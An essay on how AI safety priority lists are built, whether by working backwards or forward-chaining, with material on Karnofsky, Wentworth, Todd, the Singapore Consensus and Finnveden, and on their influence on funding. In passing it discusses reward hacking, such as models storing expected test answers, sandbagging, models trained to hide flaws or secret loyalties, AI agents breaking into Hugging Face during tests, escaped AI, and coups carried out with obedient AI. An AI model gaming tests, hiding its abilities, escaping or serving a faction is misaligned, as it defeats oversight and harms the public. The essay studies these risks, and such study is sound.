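Tasks that are easy to finish may not achieve much. One of Anthropic's goals was to write an internal report on how long it should keep customers' data, since old conversations can help it detect misuse. It finished the report on time and then began a major project on the subject, but decided not to set a public goal for that project. Outsiders could therefore check that the report existed, but not whether the company's practices had improved.

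Publishing details also creates a risk when the goal is security, because a thief could use a precise list of weaknesses before the company fixes them. Anthropic removes some details from its public Roadmap for this reason, and shares the full version with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

Planners can reduce these problems by dividing near-term goals more finely than distant ones. Anthropic has moved toward this approach. Its Roadmap describes work for the next several months, while its policy no longer lists specific controls for future AI. The policy instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained each danger. Karnofsky thought early company policies had been too specific.

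After the change, someone still has to decide what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. In an online discussion started by Greenblatt, one participant mostly agreed that Anthropic's policy was toothless, and gave safety cases as an example of a subjective standard.

Bowman had proposed a way to check for this problem, which he called the LeCun Test after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who is sceptical about the dangers of advanced AI. In the test, another company adopts the same policy under a leader who thinks most worries about AGI are nonsense. A well-written policy should still make that company behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious. A detailed rule can pass because it leaves the leader little room for interpretation, and a broader one can pass if somebody independent decides whether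 the company has met it. Bowman found it hard to see how Anthropic's policy could pass without outside organisations in that role, but Anthropic's executives still make the final decision.

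## Lists built from available work and points of agreement

Nobody knows how to test whether some of the goals on Bowman's checklist, such as aligning AI far more capable than people, have been met. A planner can avoid this problem by forward-chaining, which means starting with work that people can do and check now. Some lists made this way collect projects that look useful and are ready to start, and others collect measures that people with very different end states in mind can all support.

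### The case for starting with the work at hand

One argument for forward-chaining is that nobody can foresee the route to a safe transition, as Karnofsky's own predictions illustrate. He used to expect developers to make AI powerful by rewarding it for results on long, open-ended tasks, such as making money by any means, which he thought would teach it to seek power. By July 2025, as he told 80,000 Hours, developers had got further than he expected with short tasks that are easy to check, mostly in programming. He thought they might reach very powerful AI without ever using the kind of training he had feared. A planner who had worked backwards from his earlier prediction could have spent years preparing for the wrong kind of training.

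*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends sketching several scenarios, and what would produce a good outcome in each, before working out any of them in detail. Its model is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report on avoiding extinction, which does this for four scenarios. The first few scenarios matter most because they cover most of the probability, and dividing them further soon makes the plan too complicated to be useful. A planner who can't predict which scenario will happen may still find that three of the four share a requirement.

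Another argument is that people learn whether an idea works only by trying it. One of Karnofsky's examples concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without really doing it. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that stores the answers the tests expect instead of calculating them. Developers would miss some of the exercises that reward cheating if they tried to remove them all. They can instead tell the model during training that such tricks are allowed, then tell it the opposite when people start using it. Because the model had permission, training does not reward it for disobeying. Karnofsky said this apparently works to some extent. Someone reasoning back from a safe transition probably would not have discovered this method.

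Researchers at Anthropic think existing techniques can probably align early AGI, at least under ideal circumstances, without any deep breakthrough. Since they don't expect to understand alignment well enough in time, they propose to keep catching and correcting mistakes, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. They admit that this approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments that a system is safe.

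The feedback may also concern the wrong problem. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models hadn't yet posed the hard version of oversight, in which people can't judge an AI system's work by looking at it. A reviewer might want an AI's help with a very long record of a model's actions, but only because of its length. Good results from checking current models are weak evidence about models whose work nobody can follow.

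The last argument is that easy improvements are worth having on any route to a safe transition. Karnofsky again uses the campaign for cage-free eggs as his model. Advocates for farm animals had been handing out leaflets and hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. In a legislature, many interest groups fight over every line of a bill, but a food company might agree to a pledge after ten protesters turned up. The campaign worked only because the change cost companies little and made a real difference to the hens. It aimed to improve the hens' lives, which is a much lower standard than giving them good lives.

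Karnofsky would like people to work out AI safeguards cheap enough that a company can adopt them without falling behind. Each one raises the baseline from which any later law would start. He doesn't think such safeguards are enough, though. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to get the risk down to a low level unless government policy played an important part.

Karnofsky also thinks almost any work on AI can backfire. An alignment technique that works moderately well might give people false confidence, draw researchers away from a better one, or help whoever controls the AI seize power. His interviewer, Wiblin, put the odds that a good project helps rather than harms over the next few decades at about 60 to 40, if it has any effect. Karnofsky thought the odds were barely better than even for anyone hoping to improve the very long-term future. If the possible good and harm are equally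 large, a project with odds of 51 to 49 has only a fiftieth of the expected value of one that is certain to succeed. A cheap project may still be justified at those odds, though it could still do harm by some routes.

### The work that nobody finds convenient

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the main case against forward-chaining in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares his field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park and looks for them under a streetlight because that's where he can see. Wentworth thinks most researchers choose problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them.

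He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, even if someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob studies debate between AI systems and soon has some small results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him because they can see his results but can't tell whether those results matter.

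Differences in who gives up can change what a field works on. In a hypothetical field of 100 people, half work on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, 80 per cent of those working on hard problems and 20 per cent of those working on easy ones leave. After two years, 2 people remain on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, so 94 per cent of the field is doing easy work, although no one decided that it should.

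Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. He describes a chief executive who wants to build AGI quickly and hears from two safety experts. One expert's views rule out racing and the other's might allow it, so the executive adopts the second expert's views as company policy. Wentworth also describes a researcher who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, turns back to something easier within seconds and finds a justification afterwards. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, who he says are more likely to see how to start on the hard part, and letting them form their own community.

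Wentworth's essay takes it as given that most researchers are working on the wrong things and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. A critical reviewer wrote that much of what he complains about is sensible, since people should prefer problems they can make progress on. Another reviewer liked the essay but thought that researchers with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at a solution.

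Even granting these objections, if researchers leave a problem whenever they can't show results, the field will concentrate on easy problems, whether or not those matter most. A funder therefore can't assume an area is important because it is busy and productive.

### Karnofsky's 39 examples

Karnofsky recommends what he calls "well-scoped object-level work". A project is well-scoped if it has a definite aim and people can see whether they achieved it. It is object-level if it acts on the problem itself, for instance by making a safeguard work, instead of persuading others to care. 80,000 Hours counted 39 such projects in its 2025 interview with him. The table gives examples from the main groups. The tests in the last column are illustrations and don't come from Karnofsky.

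| Group | Examples | How people might see that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stop models from cheating on their tasks | The model cheats less where researchers can check |
| Models trained to misbehave | Train models to hide flaws in code, or to serve someone secretly, and study how to detect this | A method finds flaws that other researchers planted |
| Tests of ability | Find out whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is | Testers recover an ability that a model was trained to hide |
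| Security | Let AI do most AI research without being able to sabotage it | Hired attackers try to corrupt the research and fail |
| Relations between people and AI | Let a model end a conversation; track how many people say they love a chatbot | The feature works and the survey gives a figure, but neither shows whether anyone is better off |
| Pandemics | Develop better masks and stockpile them | The masks pass a standard test and enough are in store |

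Karnofsky claimed that the shift from theory to work with visible results went well beyond alignment research. Around 2016, people worried about AI could develop theories, raise awareness or recruit others, but they rarely knew whether any of it was working. At Open Philanthropy, praise for a colleague's work was little more than an opinion. He thought that by 2025 someone could join an organisation, get a manager and an assignment, and find out whether they had succeeded. He considered this a healthier way for most people to work. He also wondered whether colleagues who celebrated public warnings about AI were pleased that the risk was falling or only that others agreed with them.

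The change is real, but it comes partly from a lower standard. In 2022, the appendix to his research questions, *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, still listed well-scoped alignment research relevant to the hardest parts of the problem as something to look for. The 2025 examples need only a clear aim and a visible result.

What the list includes or omits may not mean much. Karnofsky warned that he worked at an AI company, hadn't surveyed the whole field for some time and was mentioning only work he happened to know about. Many of the projects are easiest for people with access to a company's best models.

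He advised people to find several options that could plausibly be the best, then choose the one where they would thrive. Past a certain point, he thinks, estimates of a job's impact are so uncertain that enthusiasm and skill are better guides. He was wary of people forcing themselves into jobs they hate for a theoretical benefit.

This is sensible advice for one person, but if everyone follows it, some work may go undone. In the same interview, Wiblin said he would be sad to see any leading AI company without staff who would argue for cheap safety measures. Karnofsky agreed that a few such people could make a large difference. But he expected anyone who joined a company with no safety staff to have a terrible time, and thought people who had chosen companies that needed them more had often come away disappointed. He roughly suggested that of every ten talented people focused on safety, eight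 or nine should choose the most responsible company and one or two should go elsewhere, and that people could even decide at random. Personal fit alone wouldn't produce this split across the field.

### Todd's 11 priorities

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, chose items for his list by looking for agreement. His *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026) begins with disputes that may never end, such as whether to halt AI or race China, and whether to have one national project or publish every model. He prefers measures that look helpful, or at least roughly neutral, from many points of view. Among those, he looks for the most neglected relative to how much good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios.

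| Priority | One thing people could do |
|---|---|
| Speed up alignment and control research before AI itself speeds up | Use several weaker AI systems to monitor a stronger one |
| Make clear what AI can already do | Create a body that tests new models and publishes the results |
| Agree on red lines and emergency responses | Design chips that people can track and switch off if an AI system escapes |
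| Prepare for an international slowdown | Work out how countries could verify one |
| Keep a balance of power | Build up AI expertise in countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom |
| Secure the AI companies | Make stealing a model slower and possible for fewer attackers |
| Remove the worst risks from engineered pandemics | Check wastewater for genetic material that is growing exponentially |
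| Prepare for what follows AGI | Develop proposals for governing space |
| Prepare to use AI for all of this | Arrange money and computing power for use at very short notice |
| Inform people and train them | Get more officials who understand the technology |
| Improve the list | Study what should be on it |

Todd includes the last item because he thinks any of these measures could make things worse. His evidence of agreement is also informal. He looked for common ground among the people he most respects on the subject, and he doesn't say how many there were or how much they agreed.

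A rule like this can reject the option with the highest expected value. Suppose three views of AI are equally likely. An indefinite pause would be worth 90 units under the first but do 20 units of harm under the second and 40 under the third. Independent testing of models would be worth 5 units under each. The pause has an expected value of 10 units and testing has an expected value of 5, but only testing satisfies the rule.

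There are good reasons to accept that drawback. The figure of 90 would be a guess, probably by someone who already favours a pause. Contested goals also attract opponents. If supporters and opponents of a pause each spend a million dollars lobbying the same legislators, their efforts may cancel out, when both could have funded testing instead.

Todd supports a temporary slowdown but doubts that an indefinite pause is feasible or even desirable. He thinks one extra year could greatly reduce the risk if it came just as AI became able to speed up its own development. He thinks it would be even better if a burst of progress that might otherwise take 3 to 12 months were spread over ten years. He therefore recommends working out the details and building support now, so that a plan is ready if governments suddenly become willing to slow AI down, for instance after an AI system escapes.

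Much of this work would help supporters of a lasting halt too, but they would also need to track or restrict research on better algorithms. If such research halved the computing power needed for a dangerous system every year, the system would need half as much after a one-year slowdown, and inspectors could probably cope. After ten years it would need about a thousandth, and inspecting large data centres might no longer be enough. People preparing for a one-year delay have little reason to work on this problem, and nothing on Todd's list covers it.

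Not every item on the list passes the rule easily. Todd suggests that countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan might build data centres or even a leading AI company to keep a balance of power. People who mainly fear misaligned AI would usually want fewer such companies, while those who mainly fear that a small group will seize power would want more. Todd opposes both a single leading project and publishing everything, which is a compromise between the two camps rather than a measure that both already support.

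Another way to build a list is to start by looking for neglected work. Rethink Priorities commissioned a broad review of AI safety for this purpose, and the resulting *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* narrowed the search to two areas, public advocacy about existential risk and making transformative AI go well for animals. Looking for points of agreement would probably not have led to either area. For each idea, the review gives a theory of change, any organisations already involved, and some pros and cons.

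### The Singapore Consensus

Unlike Todd, who looked for agreement by himself, the government of Singapore brought people together to find it. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as people from universities, civil society and government safety institutes, all contributing as individuals.

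The writers updated a list from 2025. They had drawn on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 29 governments, and on other recent attempts to set research priorities. They sent the draft to a 14-person steering committee and to everyone at a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. They then revised it through several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to keep what the participants broadly agreed on. The account of this process includes no vote or ranking, so a reader can't tell whether an item had strong support or was kept because nobody strongly objected.

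The research falls into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient. Resilience got its own section in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. Priorities include developing tests that still work when a model detects them and verifying the AI systems that companies now use to oversee other AI. This verification work brings researchers closer to the hard version of oversight that Hubinger described.

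Rivals can agree on such work partly because they lose little by sharing it. Casper and Mindermann compare it to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety standards. Building a list from points of agreement is a good way to find work that can start immediately. It also favours whatever companies and countries find convenient, so the list is unlikely to include a requirement that would make one of them lose its lead.

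The list avoids other disputes by covering technical research and leaving out research on AI policy, so participants didn't have to agree on whether anyone should halt AI. It does include research on hardware that would let companies or countries prove they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets. Supporters of a halt need such hardware, and so do people who want only a brief slowdown. Contested goals can often be divided into parts like this, which rivals may agree to study even if they would never endorse the goal itself.

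However, the missing step is often not research. The Consensus acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. For example, it describes the science of keeping sexual abuse material out of AI systems as comparatively mature, and says the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. Someone working backwards from the goal of fewer incidents would put enforcement near the top of the list.

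### Resilience without an assumed end state

Todd and most of the people in Singapore treat very powerful AI as a possibility worth preparing for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the picture of the future from which many lists work backwards. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations mostly remaining in control. They say people at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile.

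Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probabilities that planners multiply together. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident because there have been many, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the policies' main assumptions prove wrong. They also give a moral reason: a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Paying for better defences passes this test more easily than requiring a licence to develop AI.

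Their general answer is resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example through research on risks and technical expertise in government
- defences that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
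- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make superintelligent AI harder to control, such as encouraging competition and the release of open models

They hope that people with very different views can agree on the first three groups, and many of the measures overlap with Todd's list and the Singapore Consensus. This overlap is more informative than agreement among people who share a theory, because the reasons differ. But many of the shared measures help people notice a problem or prepare for it without settling what anyone should do if a warning comes.

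The fourth group is harder to defend. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments can change course on competition policy, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights. According to Casper and Mindermann, open models are about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities.

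Narayanan and Kapoor raise a serious objection to restricting powerful AI to a few developers. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so the restrictions would have to become harsher over time. If everyone relied on a few models, a single weakness could affect everyone, much as computer worms once spread through machines running Windows. And if the restrictions failed, people who had counted on them might have few other defences. A planner who considers secure model weights essential can still accept this point and ask what would limit the damage if the weights were stolen.

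Events since 2025 have weakened the essay's view that the danger comes mainly from how people deploy AI rather than from its development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during tests. The essay also predicted that automated searches for software flaws would favour defenders. By July 2026, new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent, and the Singapore Consensus reported that scientists broadly expected disruption within months. Defenders could still gain the advantage, since they can use the same models to repair the flaws, but they may not have decades to adapt.

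### When each method is the better one

Forward-chaining works best when each improvement helps by itself and people can soon see its effects and reverse it if it goes wrong. Working backwards is better when partial success is worth little, or when a step takes so long that someone must start before the need is obvious.

Karnofsky used an example from security to explain to 80,000 Hours which problems a company can usefully work on alone. In it, ten companies have similarly capable models. If three of them make their models impossible to steal, a determined government will steal from one of the other seven, and the world is hardly safer. But if three of them can prove that nobody has secretly altered their models, customers have three suppliers they can trust instead of none. A company can therefore usefully work on preventing secret alterations by itself, but preventing theft requires a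 plan that covers all ten companies, including those that don't want to take part.

Timing can matter as much as structure. Todd's emergency switch for AI chips would be of little use if designers started on it after an AI system had escaped, because the system could run on chips without the switch. Better masks, by contrast, can help in an ordinary epidemic, so a manufacturer has a reason to improve them even without a theory of how AI might cause a pandemic.

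The choice also depends on who is making it. Someone looking for a job knows more about their own abilities than about the next 20 years of AI, so they can reasonably pick a good project they would enjoy. A large funder can see which steps nobody is working on and can pay people to keep working on a hard problem after a first year without results. A group of rival governments may make no progress unless it starts with what they all accept.

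A funder can also check one kind of list against the other by writing down what its preferred end state requires, then marking each requirement that people are already working on because the work is convenient or widely supported. For a lasting halt, it would mark the Singapore research on proving compliance, but probably not restrictions on research into more efficient algorithms. It would then have to pay for work on those restrictions directly or explain how a halt could last without them.

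## What the lists left out and whether that changed later priorities

A funder who compares lists in this way will find subjects that one author includes and another leaves out. An author can leave a subject out for several reasons. Someone whose packing list has no umbrella may be listing only clothes, may expect a friend to bring one, may think the wind would break any umbrella, or may not have thought about rain. A reminder about the weather helps only in the last case. If the friend is supposed to bring the umbrella, it is more useful to check that the friend knows.

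### Why a subject is missing

Some authors left subjects out on purpose. Karnofsky's 2023 list, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, omits AI welfare, pandemics and people who use obedient AI to seize power because they fall outside the focus stated in its title. A reader who took it for a complete list of requirements for a safe transition might wrongly conclude that Karnofsky thought those subjects didn't matter.

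Lukas Finnveden's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (January 2024), a series of lists hosted by Forethought, instead covers projects that are not mainly about controlling AI or aligning it with what people intend.

Authors also omit work because they expect someone else to do it or think it can't succeed. Karnofsky wrote in the playbook that people trying to reduce existential risk seemed to put little emphasis on information security, and he had heard both reasons. Some left it to the professionals AI companies would hire, and others thought theft was impossible to prevent. Evidence that companies hadn't hired enough good people would change the first group's mind, while the second group needed an example of a company that had made theft much harder.

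Karnofsky probably left pandemic defences such as masks and vaccines off his list about AI because Open Philanthropy had a separate biosecurity programme. He never gave this as his reason, but in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that one could treat pandemics as a completely independent issue. He included them that time because AI could help people make biological weapons, or might release one on its own.

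It is hard to show that an author didn't think of something, but Karnofsky admitted to one such omission. When he and METR designed responsible scaling policies in 2023, they expected companies to revise their commitments as they learned more. He told 80,000 Hours that revising them was painful in a way that neither he nor METR had envisioned. Their design lacked a way for a company to change a promise without appearing to break it.

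A danger can also be missing from a list, or low on it, because the author considered it and judged it small. In the same interview, Karnofsky called AI-assisted hacking the least compelling of the four dangers that company policies and draft laws usually cover. He argued that past attacks on power and water systems had done little damage, that operators had usually restarted the equipment within hours, and that defenders could go back to less convenient ways of checking who someone is. Todd noted that by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found a software flaw that human reviewers had missed for 27 years. Karnofsky may still be right, since this is evidence of a new ability and not of a catastrophe, but it makes past attacks a weaker guide to future ones.

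### Five years of lists

The table shows whether seven subjects appear in Karnofsky's 2022 research questions, his 2023 playbook, two lists from 2024, the projects he described in 2025, and Todd's 2026 priorities. The 2024 column combines Finnveden's series with Bowman's checklist for Anthropic. "Yes" means a subject has its own item, and "in passing" means the author mentioned it under another item.

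| Subject | 2022 questions | 2023 playbook | 2024 Finnveden and Bowman | 2025 projects | 2026 Todd | First item of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance after transformative AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2022 |
| Information security | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2023 |
| AI welfare | In passing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2024 |
| Power grabs by people using AI | In passing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2024 |
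| Preparing a slowdown | In passing | In passing | Yes | No | Yes | 2024 |
| Pandemic defence | No | No | In passing | Yes | Yes | 2025 |
| Emergency shutdown of an escaped AI system | No | No | No | No | Yes | 2026 |

The dates show when these authors took up a subject, which may be long after someone else did. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an off switch in 2025, a year before one appeared on Todd's list.

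The table also makes the later lists look more complete than they are, because people considered all seven of its subjects important by 2026. A table of subjects from 2022 would make them look less complete. For example, Karnofsky wanted to know which result in alignment research would deserve a $1 billion prize, and none of the later lists addresses that question.

A subject can drop out when an author switches to a different kind of list. Karnofsky included governance after transformative AI in his 2022 list of questions but not in his 2025 list of projects. By then he was recommending work whose success people could observe, and nobody can soon see whether a proposal for governing a transformed world would work. Preparing for an international slowdown may be missing for the same reason.

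### Finnveden's projects other than alignment

Finnveden's series has four parts. The first three cover governance during very fast technological growth, helping people reach accurate beliefs, and the possible sentience and rights of digital minds. The fourth covers backup plans for misaligned AI and better cooperation between AI systems.

Most of the projects would be useful even if everyone knew that AI would be aligned. The backup plans are for the case where people can't align AI and fail to keep it out of positions of power. People might still be able to influence its character, for instance by making it more willing to cooperate. Finnveden's favourite backup project is to study which features of an AI system's personality are easy to influence.

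He described many of the projects as informal notes that needed more thought before anyone could start. He tagged the projects by the skills they required, such as machine learning, philosophy or advocacy, so that readers could search for work that suited them. He wrote that the lists were not exhaustive and that few of the ideas were his own.

Finnveden's argument for the governance projects in *Project Ideas: Governance During Explosive Technological Growth* (2024) starts from the speed of change. He calculates that if the world economy doubled in a year, it would be growing about 30 times as fast as it was when he wrote. If technology sped up by the same factor, inventions that would normally take a century would arrive in a little over three years. Governments would have that long to deal with, say, cheap nuclear weapons, mass-produced drones that can kill and machines that reliably detect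 lies.

Finnveden suggests several rules for such a period:

- No company or country may start an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI) unless another has already started one or most other nations agree.
- Economic and technological growth may never exceed a fixed limit, perhaps five times the rate of 2023.
- When AI reaches a certain level, governments call a constitutional convention of perhaps 1,000 people, drawn from nations in proportion to their populations, to decide how to go on.

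He wanted researchers to check what each rule would do with only partial support. A growth limit that half the world obeys might leave the other half in control of the future. The limit would then need universal support, and partial progress may be worse than none. All three rules would also need a way for countries to verify each other's compliance. One technical project is therefore to design chips so that governments can restrict those suitable for training AI without restricting the rest.

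Finnveden's first project was to make a public case that explosive growth is likely and risky. He saw a danger that readers might respond by trying to achieve it before anyone else, but he still thought it better for people to know what was coming. In his view, most people already believed that advanced AI would bring power, but few expected growth fast enough to frighten them.

### How good would the future be with aligned AI?

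One commenter on Karnofsky's 2022 list tentatively suggested adding the question of how good the future will be if transformative AI is aligned. Some people expect it to be wonderful because they think most people have good values on reflection and AI would help them deliberate and cooperate. Others expect AI to serve people with poor values, or expect competition to erode whatever good values people have.

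The answer affects which work is worth more. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that AI will be aligned, and that a future with aligned AI would achieve 30 per cent of the good that is possible, while a future with misaligned AI would achieve none. The expected result is 24 per cent. Raising the chance of alignment to 0.9 would lift it to 27 per cent, but raising the quality of the aligned future from 30 to 40 per cent would lift it to 32. If the aligned future were already 90 per cent as good as possible, the same two improvements would give 81 and 80 per cent, and alignment would be slightly the better choice. (All the figures are illustrations.)

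The commenter asked how likely a good outcome was once alignment had succeeded. Karnofsky asked two similar questions, how to value different long-run outcomes and what a realistic best case would look like, but neither covers that likelihood. The commenter later doubted whether their own question was well framed, since it combined several that might be better kept apart.

The subject wasn't new in 2022 either. The commenter's suggested reading included essays from 2012 and 2013 by Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, whom Karnofsky later credited as major influences on his playbook. A list can therefore omit a question even when people close to its author have been discussing it for ten years.

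Forethought later devoted a research programme, Better Futures, to the question. One of the main proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* is to keep options open by preventing autocracy after AGI. The essay calls this way of thinking "still embryonic". There is no evidence that the 2022 comment led to the programme.

### How to tell whether a list had any influence

Money arriving after somebody named a gap doesn't show that naming it changed priorities. If a resident writes to the local paper that the town needs a bakery, and one opens two years later, the baker may have read the letter, or a new housing estate may have brought enough customers to support a shop. The evidence for the letter's influence would be better if the baker mentioned it, if the resident had lent the money, or if the shop sold the unusual rye bread the letter asked for.

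The funding records for AI are incomplete. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, warned that Open Philanthropy's grants database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work. The database generally left out grants by donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors supplied about 15 per cent of the money in 2024. In 2025 they gave more than $200 million of a total of over $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The organisation may therefore have directed money to a subject even if the database lists no grants for it.

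The clearest change in these records is in Coefficient Giving's funding for technical safety research, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The organisation attributes the increase largely to more capable AI models, which made safety experiments more practical. As a result, the field came to lack money and people more than useful approaches. Coefficient Giving then published a detailed request for proposals.

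In 2022 Karnofsky asked for well-scoped research that would let funders spend more, and three years later they were spending more. But the funder attributes much of this change to new models rather than to the kind of argument he had hoped for. Models improved throughout this period, so they could also explain any change in priorities that is credited to a list.

Berger, the organisation's chief executive, also wrote that even a good theoretical paper on how to use AI for safety research is a long way from a funding plan. He wanted Coefficient Giving to take more responsibility for whole problems. But he also wanted to avoid treating grantees almost like subcontractors who carry out the funder's vision, which is a risk for any funder with a list of requirements.

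### Governance of rapid change

Karnofsky pointed out this gap in 2022, writing that AI companies had very little to say about what they would do with aligned transformative AI, and that a convincing vision of a good outcome would easily be worth billions of dollars. Two years later, Finnveden proposed a similar project and referred readers to Karnofsky's version. This is direct evidence that the earlier list influenced the later one, or at least that Finnveden knew of Karnofsky's proposal and thought it worth repeating.

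*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a longer paper that Forethought published in March 2025, sorts the challenges into ten groups. They include new weapons, the concentration of power, digital minds, the governance of space and disruption to how people form beliefs. The last group, "unknown unknowns", is for whatever the other nine missed. Forethought's recommendations include starting early to design institutions for new areas of governance, such as the rights of digital beings.

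Open Philanthropy issued its first request for proposals on AI governance in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* covers six areas:

- technical methods that support governance
- government policy
- the policies of leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis and threat modelling

None of the six is specifically about governing the world after transformative AI, though an applicant might have fitted such a project under law or strategic analysis. The request concentrated on catastrophic harm. The first extreme risk Open Philanthropy mentioned in the original version was that misaligned AI could permanently disempower humanity or drive it extinct.

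The shift in staff was clearer than the shift in funding. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on broad questions of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), all left in 2025. Coefficient Giving was sad to lose them, but named Forethought and METR as good places for this kind of work and said it could support some of it. It was also considering rebuilding its own research team, because it needed people who could turn outside research into plans for grants.

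Coefficient Giving closed the governance request in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. This is a step towards working backwards, since the funder now considers what is missing as well as the proposals it receives. It also announced that it had hired Caleb Watney to lead its US AI policy work. But neither decision shows that governance after transformative AI has become a priority.

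Forethought says on its fundraising page, *Donate*, that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems. The ranking includes many of the challenges in the March 2025 paper. Forethought has an obvious reason to mention this to donors, but the claim is specific and 80,000 Hours could contradict it.

The number of people working on what follows AGI has grown much less than the number of lists that mention it. Todd wrote in 2026 that only tens of people worldwide were working on the subject, which includes digital minds and the governance of space, while thousands worked full time on his priorities as a whole. Four years after Karnofsky asked his question, the subject had a research organisation and a place in an influential ranking, but no large funding programme that anyone can trace to his list.

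### Power grabs by people using AI

In the 2022 questions, Karnofsky touched on the danger of AI-assisted coups when he asked which country or company should develop transformative AI first. Finnveden gave the danger its own entry, "Avoiding AI-assisted human coups", and thanked Carl Shulman for discussing it with him.

He described two routes to a coup. In one, the people who develop powerful AI gain enough technology and intellectual labour to overthrow a government. In the other, AI removes a protection that exists inside every institution, which is that people can refuse orders. A general who orders a coup today needs soldiers to obey, but he could act without them if AI systems did their work and the systems' makers had trained them to obey without question.

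The projects are meant to block the two routes. For the first, researchers could work out when a company's AI is powerful enough to need close government oversight. For the second, they could list situations in which an AI system's usual sources of authority would disagree, such as when a president orders something a court has forbidden. Developers would then have to decide in advance what the system should do and train it accordingly. They would also need controls to stop a few employees from secretly retraining it to be loyal to them.

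Funding followed within the year, when the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million on 31 October 2024 for projects against AI-driven concentration of power. The grant description emphasises market competition and decentralised innovation, which are much broader concerns than coups, and nothing in it points to Finnveden's list.

Finnveden then developed the idea in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which he wrote with Davidson and Rose Hadshar and which Forethought's *Our research* page dates to April 2025. According to Forethought, 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration as the world's second most pressing problem, and Forethought advises staff at leading AI companies on the risk. Forethought also employs someone to turn the research into policy proposals and ways to check AI systems for secret loyalties. Most of the published answers to the Summit on Existential Security's 2026 poll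 also favoured more effort against this kind of takeover.

In 2026, Longview Philanthropy made the largest offer of funding explicitly for work on extreme power concentration. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited applications in twelve areas, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, and closed on 2 July. In the announcement, *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, a Longview programme officer called the problem possibly one of the most important and neglected in the world.

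The reasoning in this request closely resembles Finnveden's. Longview Philanthropy describes three ways power could become concentrated. AI could replace the employees, soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs, a small group could keep the best AI for itself, or someone could make AI loyal to one person. All three appear in the 2024 list. Zach Freitas-Groff, a programme officer at Longview, has also publicly recommended Forethought and praised its influence on how AI companies think about coups.

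Someone who helped write the 2024 list also wrote the 2025 report, and someone at the funder knew and admired Forethought's work before recommending it to other donors. This is therefore the strongest of the three cases for influence, although the report and personal conversations probably deserve most of the credit. Longview doesn't give either the list or the report as a reason for its request. The argument about soldiers who refuse orders also predates AI, so two people could easily have reached it independently.

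More capable models explain part of the change too. Longview says steps towards such a seizure of power could plausibly become hard to reverse within five years, citing AI's growing ability to work on long tasks by itself and the possible automation of AI research. The danger was easier to dismiss in 2022, when AI systems couldn't replace officials because they couldn't do their jobs.

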